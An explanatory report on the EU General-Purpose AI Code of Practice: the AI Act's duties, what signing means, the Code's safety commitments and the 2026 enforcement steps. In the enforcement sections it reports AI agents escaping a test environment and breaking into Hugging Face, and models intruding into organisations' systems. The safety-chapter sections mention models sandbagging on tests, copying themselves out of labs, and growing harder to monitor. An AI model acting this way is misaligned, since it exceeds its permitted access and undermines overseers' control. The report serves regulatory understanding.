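# Which newer AI labs signed the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and what their signatures show

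## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can sign to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act applies to them whether or not they sign. The Code came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories range from Google and Microsoft to companies only a few years old.

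The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU's legislators adopted in June 2024. The European Commission describes it in *AI Act* as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that ranks job applications, and it regulates them more strictly the more risk they pose. A model is the trained network underneath a system such as a chatbot, and the same company or another one can also build it into a search engine or a coding assistant. A separate chapter, Chapter V, covers the most versatile models, and the Code is meant to help companies comply with it.

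### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act's definitions determine whether a young company has any duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it has stood since July 2026, gives the current wording. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

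That wording does not specify how general a model must be to qualify, so the Commission has added a yardstick, which its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives as 10^23 operations of training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is a crude proxy for ability, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

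A provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free, so a lab that offers its model as a free download can still be a provider. A lab in California or Beijing that supplies a model to European customers has the same duties as one in Paris, and in most cases it must also appoint a representative in the EU before launch.

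The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company can count as having placed a model on the market even if it never offers the model separately, for instance if it builds the model into an app or runs it internally for a process essential to a service it sells to others. The FAQ also states that a company that adjusts (fine-tunes) somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. A start-up that adapts an existing open model may therefore look like an AI lab yet owe few or none of the duties in Chapter V.

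The Act also defines a smaller class of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition ties these risks to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model belongs to the class if it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

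Because capabilities are hard to measure and open to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the yardstick for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the extra duties apply. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out.

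The presumption is imperfect because a lab with better methods can reach the same ability with less compute. This is presumably why the Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission describes the threshold as under review, but Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the consolidated legal text of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. The test also ignores a company's size and age. A two-year-old lab with enough money for one very large training run falls into the same class as Google, while a much older firm that trains modest models does not.

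### The duties, and how the Code maps onto them

Three articles of the Act matter most for the Code.

- Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to inform companies that build on the model, to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to publish a summary of the content used for training.
- Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, in addition, to test their models (including by attacking them on purpose), to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the model and the hardware it runs on.
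- Article 56 gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, the task of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice that cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

Article 53 exempts providers from its two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture and usage information. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

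Articles 53 and 55 are short and do not explain what a sufficient risk assessment looks like. The Code supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. Companies could therefore argue over the text before deciding whether to sign it. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 under Article 56, but the experts delivered it about ten weeks late. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, places the Code "at the centre of heated discussions".

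The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* links the Transparency and Copyright chapters to Article 53 of the Act, which applies to all providers, and the Safety and Security chapter to Article 55, which applies only to the small number with systemic-risk models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Transparency chapter covers Article 53's two documentation duties and the Copyright chapter covers its copyright policy requirement. Neither chapter covers the article's remaining duty, a public summary of training content, for which the European Commission has issued a separate template. A lab that signed and followed every chapter would still have to publish that summary under the Act.

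Article 56 also lets providers whose models pose no systemic risk adhere only to the parts of a code that concern Article 53. If such a provider signs the Safety and Security chapter too, it commits to measures it currently has no duty to take.

After the Code was published, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, confirmed that it is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The adequacy assessment under Article 56 concerns only whether the text of a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The two bodies completed it before any signatory had a record of following the Code. Providers that do not rely on the Code still have these duties and must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means.

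### The dates and the maximum fine

The rules have arrived in stages.

| Date | What happens | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Code comes out | Article 56, which had set 2 May 2025 as the deadline |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply | Article 113 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, begin | Article 113 |
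| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111 |

Providers already had obligations in the year between the second and third rows. A lab that launched a model in Europe in November 2025, for example, had to have its documentation, copyright policy and training summary in place from the day of launch, but for the next nine months the AI Office could not formally demand documents or fine the lab. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. If the same lab had launched an earlier model in June 2025, it would have until August 2027 to bring that one into line, so it could be under full enforcement for the newer model while still within the time limit for the older one.

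In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the enforcement powers were due to begin. It changed none of the dates in the table, although many headlines about it concerned delay. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) singles out the delay for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment or exam-scoring tools, as the most consequential change. The main rules for those systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The marked-up text from Osborne Clarke still has August 2025 as the start of Chapter V and August 2027 as the deadline for older models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, counts eleven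 changes and finds none that rolls back a rule already in force.

The amending law made minor changes to the regime. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. The original Act gave that task to the AI Office and the Board together. The law also sets a deadline of 2 December 2026 for AI systems, including general-purpose AI *systems*, that were on the market before August 2026 to mark the text, sound, images and video they generate in a machine-readable way. This deadline does not affect the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

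Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that infringes the Act intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the Court of Justice of the EU may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

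The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it can be a larger share of turnover for a small company than for a large one. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a lab with yearly sales of €50 million. Fines must be proportionate, and the Commission would probably not go near the maximum for a minor lapse by a small firm, but a start-up's lawyers still have to take it into account. As of early October 2026, fines have been possible for only two months, since August. Labs made their earlier decisions about the Code when they could not yet be fined.

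### What counts as a newer lab

In this report, a newer lab is a developer of general-purpose AI models founded in 2023 or later. This excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. The cut-off has no legal meaning, since the Act classifies providers by what their models can do, how they license them and occasionally company size, but not by age.

Outsiders have less evidence for judging a newer AI lab. Customers and regulators can judge an older developer by years of model releases, published test results, security failures, and promises kept or dropped. A lab that opened in 2023 has perhaps a handful of releases, and one that opened in 2025 may have only one. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on the few formal commitments that exist. A signature on the Code is attractive for this purpose because the text is the same for everyone and the Commission publishes the list of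 signatories.

People can also read too much into a signature. A newer lab's legal duties arise when it places a model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code. The signature records that the lab has undertaken to follow certain chapters. Outsiders can establish whether it does so only from what the lab publishes, what the AI Office finds, or what goes wrong. They often have enough other evidence about an older company to notice when its conduct falls short of its legal duties or its commitments, but for a lab two or three years old, the signature may be the only evidence they have.

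## What a signature changes in law

Signing the Code does not change a lab's duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. By signing, a lab declares that it will follow some or all of the Code's chapters. Whether it then follows them is a separate matter, and the Commission made this distinction when it opened the Code for signature. *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) states that providers that sign "signal their intent to adhere".

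A lab can sign the Code and then neglect its measures. Refusing to sign doesn't prevent a lab from meeting every duty in the Act by its own methods, or even from following the Code in full.

### Signing and withdrawing

According to the European Commission's General FAQ on the Code, a lab signs by completing a Signatory Form and emailing it to the AI Office. Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign the form. Any provider of a general-purpose model or "potential future provider" may sign. A start-up that has not yet released anything in Europe can therefore be a signatory before it has any duties under Chapter V.

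A lab can sign the Code at any time without breaking a rule. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, so that the AI Office would know who intended to adhere before the duties began to apply the next day. Labs that opened in 2026 could only sign after that date.

A signatory may also withdraw at any time. The Commission's FAQ covers this in one sentence, which mentions no notice period, required explanation or penalty. A lab that withdraws is then in the same position as a company that never signed.

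The Commission lists a signatory only with its consent, so a lab missing from the public list may still have signed. There are presumably few such cases, because a lab has little reason to hide its signature, so absence from the list is strong evidence that a lab has not signed. A signature also applies only to a particular version of the Code. The AI Office has undertaken to review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. Anyone who relies on a lab's 2025 signature a few years from now will have to check whether the lab signed again.

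### Full, partial and no signature

Signing mainly helps a provider prove that it complies with the Act. A provider that works from the Act alone has to persuade the AI Office that its chosen measures are good enough. A signatory can point to the measures in the Code, and the AI Office concentrates on checking whether the signatory carries them out. The Commission says signing makes the process more predictable and reduces the administrative burden.

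The Code does not give signatories immunity. It states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could in principle find that a lab had followed every measure and still infringed Article 55. The Act reserves a stronger effect, a presumption of conformity, for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Failing to follow the Code is not automatically illegal either. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, and a signatory that skipped one of the Code's measures might have protected the public equally well in another way, though it would have to explain how.

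A signature has one direct effect on penalties under Article 101, which requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets the size of a fine. The article does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A lab that kept its commitments would presumably argue for a lower fine, and one that signed and ignored them would have a weaker case for leniency.

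| | Full signature | Partial signature | No signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office monitors | Whether the lab follows the chapters that apply to its models | Whether it follows the signed chapters, and for the rest, whether its own measures satisfy the Act | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
| What the lab must prove | That it carries out the Code's measures | The same for the signed chapters; for the others, that it complies by alternative adequate means | That it complies with every applicable duty by alternative adequate means, for instance through a gap analysis |
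| What the lab loses | Nothing, though it still owes the public summary of training content, which no chapter covers | The easier route to showing compliance, for each chapter it left out | The easier route altogether; it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models |

A lab can rely on the Code only for the chapters it signs. A lab that opts out of the Copyright chapter must still have a copyright policy, because Article 53 requires one, but it cannot use the Code to show that the policy is adequate. xAI is in this position, having signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

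A lab that signs no part of the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests, as an example, a gap analysis that compares what the lab does with what the Code sets out. A lab that refused to sign because it thought the Code's safety measures excessive may therefore end up going through those same measures one at a time to explain why it does something else. It may make its case in another form, but the AI Office will probably have the Code in mind when it reads the answer.

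The Commission also warns that companies that do not adhere to the code may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, throughout a model's life. It says the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to models after release. On this reasoning, signatories get fewer requests because they have already supplied much of the information, so a lab that signed but then sent the AI Office very little would have no obvious claim to the same treatment.

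The Commission's promises to signatories are not entirely consistent. Its July 2025 invitation offered streamlined compliance to providers "who sign the Code". The following month, its announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, promised a reduced burden and greater legal certainty to those who "sign and adhere". The second wording fits better with the rest of the scheme, because the AI Office has to check that providers adhere to the Code before it can rely on their adherence.

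Signatories also take part in a Signatory Taskforce, where they regularly discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. This contact with the regulator mattered in August 2026.

### The good-faith allowance

The Code came out three weeks before the duties began, and some of its measures take much longer to put in place. The Commission's FAQ gives the example of the cybersecurity measures in the Safety and Security chapter. If a signatory did not carry out every measure immediately, the AI Office would "not necessarily" regard it as having broken its commitments. The Office would treat the lab as acting in good faith and help it adhere fully to the Code.

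Under this allowance, a lab could sign in July 2025, leave some measures undone for months, and remain in good standing with the AI Office. The date a lab signed is therefore a poor guide to when it began carrying out the measures.

The Commission set no end date for the allowance, but justified it on the grounds that the Code was new. That reason weakens with time, and a lab that had still not begun to secure its model by late 2026 could hardly use it. The allowance also applies to commitments under the Code and does not postpone the duties in the Act.

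### Signing the safety chapter without a model it applies to

A full signature commits a lab to different things depending on which models it builds. The Safety and Security chapter was written for models with systemic risk, and many smaller labs have none.

According to the Commission's FAQ, labs may sign the Safety and Security chapter even if they are not developing a model with systemic risk and do not intend to. The Commission then expects them to specify which of their models they will apply the chapter's measures to.

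Suppose a lab founded in 2024 has two models on the European market, each trained with about 10^24 operations. That is above the Commission's yardstick for general-purpose models and a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The lab signs all three chapters. If it names the larger model on its form, it has committed to assessing and reducing that model's risks, which the Act does not require. If it names neither model, the safety chapter may not apply to anything, and in practice the lab has committed only to the Transparency and Copyright chapters. The public list would show the lab as a signatory of the whole Code in both cases.

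By contrast, a lab that plans to train a much larger model doesn't have to name anything under the FAQ, because the safety chapter will apply to that model anyway. Its signature is a commitment about a model it hasn't built yet, so outsiders can't test the commitment until the lab builds it. Until then, they need to know how large the lab's models are to judge how much its signature on the safety chapter matters.

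### The first formal requests, August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates this to Monday 24 August 2026, and Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, is well placed to know. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. That cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, includes an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published on the weekend of the 29th, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines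 d'entreprises* records.

According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that companies did not have to answer. The Act does have optional requests of this name. The Mondaq note explains that they belong to the rules for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A company may decline to answer a simple request about such a system, and it risks a fine only if it replies and misleads the AI Office.

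Requests about general-purpose models fall under a different provision, Article 91, and failure to comply with one is grounds for a fine under Article 101. The recipients in August therefore had a legal duty to answer. Virkkunen had said beforehand that requests for information "will become mandatory" once the powers took effect, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A fine was therefore a remote prospect at the time of the first letter, although the duty to reply already applied.

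The AI Office asked about two subjects.

- **Safety and security.** The questions covered the protection of models against theft by people or by AI, the access that labs give to outside evaluators, what labs do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.
- **Copyright and training data.** The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these were developers that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

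The figure of 30 is slightly uncertain. Euractiv uses it only for the companies that received copyright questions, whereas the Commission's spokesman used it for all the companies that received requests (Borak 2026, reporting for the news service MLex). Both can be right if nearly every recipient got the copyright questions and a smaller number also got the safety questions. Mätzler also suggests this, since he describes additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

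The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. Borak places them in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that they included Chinese companies. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models were among them. The Commission sends a request to find out whether a company complies, not to accuse it of a breach.

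One of the safety questions shows how the Commission uses the Code to interpret the Act. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 requires testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out that expectation in detail. Mätzler similarly reads the requests as a whole to mean that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a lab that does not sign will still have trouble avoiding the Code's standard.

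### What has followed

Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that all the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

By then the Commission's attention had moved to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, agents running on OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. These demands may not have been new. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists the same subjects as the August letters (security, external evaluation and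 monitoring), and in Lisbon Virkkunen spoke of the August requests and one later set of questions.

That later set went out on 6 November and covered the incidents themselves. The Commission asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that these did not give the Commission a full picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

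Several news outlets called this an investigation, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Punto Informatico, both in October. Formally, the term was premature. Asked on 9 November what might come next, Virkkunen said that the first steps are always requests for information and that opening investigations was also possible. At that point, the Commission had not announced a fine or a finding of infringement.

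Any further step may face a legal dispute. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Both companies have signed the Code, but their signatures cannot resolve the dispute, because the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act.

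### Whether signatories got lighter treatment

The Commission had predicted that companies outside the Code might receive more requests. Nobody outside the Commission can check this directly, because that would require the recipients' names to compare with the list of signatories. The available evidence is mixed.

Virkkunen's explanation of who was left out somewhat supports the prediction. She told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already had a very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Signatories were the most likely to have had such a dialogue. In a 2025 notice on EUbusiness, the Commission had promised that the AI Office would spend the first year working closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*,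 the AI Office starts with such dialogues and uses its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

On this account, though, taking part in the dialogue spared a company, so a non-signatory that answered its emails might have done better than a signatory that did not. The AI Office chose who received its copyright questions partly by whether they had published a summary of training content, which the Code does not cover. A lab could therefore have signed all three chapters, followed every measure in them, and still have received a letter in August. The Mondaq note describes a narrower group of recipients, companies that had published no summary *and* had stayed out of the informal talks. If that is accurate, taking part in the talks was enough to avoid the letter, even for a lab with no summary. Virkkunen's own description, in which either failing was enough to receive a letter, comes from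 closer to the source.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest evidence that signatories do not get general leniency. Both signed the Code, and the Commission has publicly questioned them more closely than any other provider. The obvious reason is that their models attacked outside organisations, which no regulator would have ignored just because they had signed. It is harder to say whether a non-signatory would have fared worse. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. Its models were also involved in hacking incidents this year, according to Borak, yet Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions. The comparison is weak, because the incidents may have differed in seriousness and the Commission may have questioned Meta privately, but it gives no sign that the AI Office pursues non-signatories first.

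Signatories may therefore get the promised advantage in routine supervision, because their documents give the AI Office information it would otherwise have to request. The advantage may be small or absent once something has gone wrong. For a newer lab with no past incidents, publishing the training summary and answering the AI Office's informal questions probably did as much as signing the Code to avoid a formal request in August.

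Lighter treatment also has a drawback for anyone who relies on the AI Office to check adherence. In November the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter, which Uuk summarises, urging EU leaders to follow the requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much compute a lab has used. The AI Office has limited means to do this. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. An office of that size has good reason to accept a signatory's own account of its measures unless an incident casts doubt on them.

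## What the three chapters commit a signatory to

A full signature covers twelve commitments. Ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, and the Transparency and Copyright chapters have one each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial online edition of the Code.

Nine experts, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) begins with a lab's general plan for managing risk and ends with the records the lab keeps for years after release.

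### Writing the Framework

The first commitment is to write a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), the document in which a signatory sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. It covers the whole company, so a lab writes one Framework and keeps it up to date, however many large models it builds. It has to include:

- the levels of risk the lab distinguishes, how it decides what is acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each level
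- an estimate of when the lab will have a model above the highest level it has reached so far, with the assumptions behind the estimate
- the points in a model's life at which the lab will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of training
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and how
- who is responsible for what, and how the lab will revise the document

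The lab must have confirmed the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk, or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. "Confirmed" means that the Framework has all the approvals the lab's own governance rules require. The two-week deadline for the notification can start running before training begins, so a lab may need a confirmed Framework months before the model is finished.

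The AI Office gets access to the complete, unredacted document within five business days of confirmation. The same applies to every update, which must list what the lab changed and why.

The lab then reassesses the Framework at least every 12 months from the day it placed the model on the market, and must do so sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer suffices. One possible reason is a serious incident or near miss, which may involve a similar model from another company. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have obliged other signatories with comparable models to reassess their own Frameworks. In a reassessment, the lab checks whether its measures still suit the risks and whether it has followed them, and records any lapses and the reasons for them. The chapter does not list this assessment among the documents a lab sends to the AI Office unprompted, so the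 Office may have to ask for it.

### Finding and analysing the risks

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine four specified risks.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
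- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The lab must also search for other systemic risks specific to its model, covering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recounts a dispute during the negotiations between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society and those who wanted equal attention for harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which may already be affecting vulnerable people. The paper notes that the final list of four specified risks barely refers to fundamental rights, except to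 a limited extent under manipulation.

That criticism is fair when applied to the list of four specified risks. The wider search includes discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression among its examples, but a lab can conclude that none of these is a systemic risk of its model. It has to analyse the four specified risks regardless.

Analysis means gathering background information, testing the model, working out how it could cause harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical". Testing has stricter requirements. The lab must try to bring out the model's full capabilities, at least as well as potential misusers could, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. For most risks and test methods, the chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum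 for testing.

Before release, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the lab's own staff. These evaluators must not depend on the lab financially, operationally or through management, and the lab must give them adequate access, information and time. A lab can go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

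After release, the lab must give an "adequate number" of external evaluators (the chapter doesn't say how many) free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if it exists. The lab may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

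Labs also have to monitor how people use the model after release. At a Signatory Taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways usage data can supplement tests done before release, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), an account by the civil-society project CADE.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

Under the fourth commitment, the lab uses this analysis to decide whether to proceed. It compares each risk, and the overall risk, with the limits in its Framework, adding a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may proceed if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw it.

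This rule covers development and use as well as sale. A lab that judged a half-trained model too dangerous would have to deal with the risk before continuing training, even if it had no plans to release it that year.

### Safety and security measures

Under the fifth commitment, the lab largely chooses its own safety measures. The chapter's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The measures must withstand attempts to get around them and suit the way the lab releases the model. For example, a filter on the lab's servers gives no protection once anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere.

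The sixth commitment concerns theft and unauthorised access. The lab sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, among them AI models that try to copy themselves out of the lab's systems, and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes such a threat as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the lab at the start. This minimum doesn't expressly include foreign intelligence services, but a lab must add other attackers it expects, given what its models can do.

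An appendix lists measures to meet the goal, including encrypting the model's weights, running background checks on staff who can access them, and running models in isolated environments. A lab may replace most of these with alternatives that achieve the same objective.

The sixth commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and it stops applying to any model once the lab publishes that model's weights. A newer lab that stays behind the best open models may therefore have no obligations under this commitment.

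### The Model Report

The Framework describes the lab's general approach, and the Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) shows how the lab applied it to a particular model. In the report, the lab explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, including their limitations, and attaches any available reports from outside evaluators. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results itself.

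The lab must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the lab to be acting in good faith, but the lab must still supply an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for going ahead. The chapter does not provide for the Office to approve the report before release.

The lab updates the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or if it will put a more capable model on the market within a month. If the lab deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must do a new assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market.

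### Responsibility inside the company

The eighth commitment requires the lab to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. Board members or an independent body oversee risk management. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, outside research and products, supports and monitors them. An audit function checks that the arrangements work. The lab must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

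The commitment includes a "healthy risk culture", for which the chapter gives indicators rather than fixed rules. Two of these are telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chapter's chairs cite whistleblower protection as an example of a legal gap that the EU still needs to fill.

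The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment. It concentrates on the four roles, which most need clarification. It starts from the wording, context and purpose of the text, draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist for providers. It also considers proportionality, the EU law principle that burdens should fit their purpose, which may help small labs.

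Labs that signed in summer 2025 had no such guidance for their first 15 months, although their Frameworks already had to describe how they divided these responsibilities. Early Frameworks may differ on this point as much because the text was unclear as because some labs put in too little effort.

### Incidents, records and publication

The ninth commitment requires labs to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the lab knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

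| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

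The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises these deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Severity doesn't fully explain the differences, since labs must report a breach sooner than a death. The drafters may have given the shortest deadlines to incidents that can spread while the lab is writing its report.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the lab's response. The lab then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the lab submits a final report that analyzes the causes. Submitting a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

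The tenth commitment covers records and publication. For ten years after placing a model on the market, the lab keeps detailed documentation and gives it to the AI Office on request. It publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The public therefore has no general right to the documents the AI Office receives, and the lab is the first to judge how much it needs to publish.

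### How much the lab decides for itself

The chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk, so each lab sets its own risk tiers, acceptance criteria and size of safety margin. The tiers are levels of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Labs must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

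Two labs with equally capable models could set different limits under the Code. One might decide that a model is too dangerous if it gives a biology student real help with a known pathogen, and the other only if it helps an expert design a new one. Both limits are measurable, and the same test results could require the first lab to stop but allow the second to go ahead. The AI Office could challenge the second lab's reasoning, but the Code sets no limit of its own that the Office could cite.

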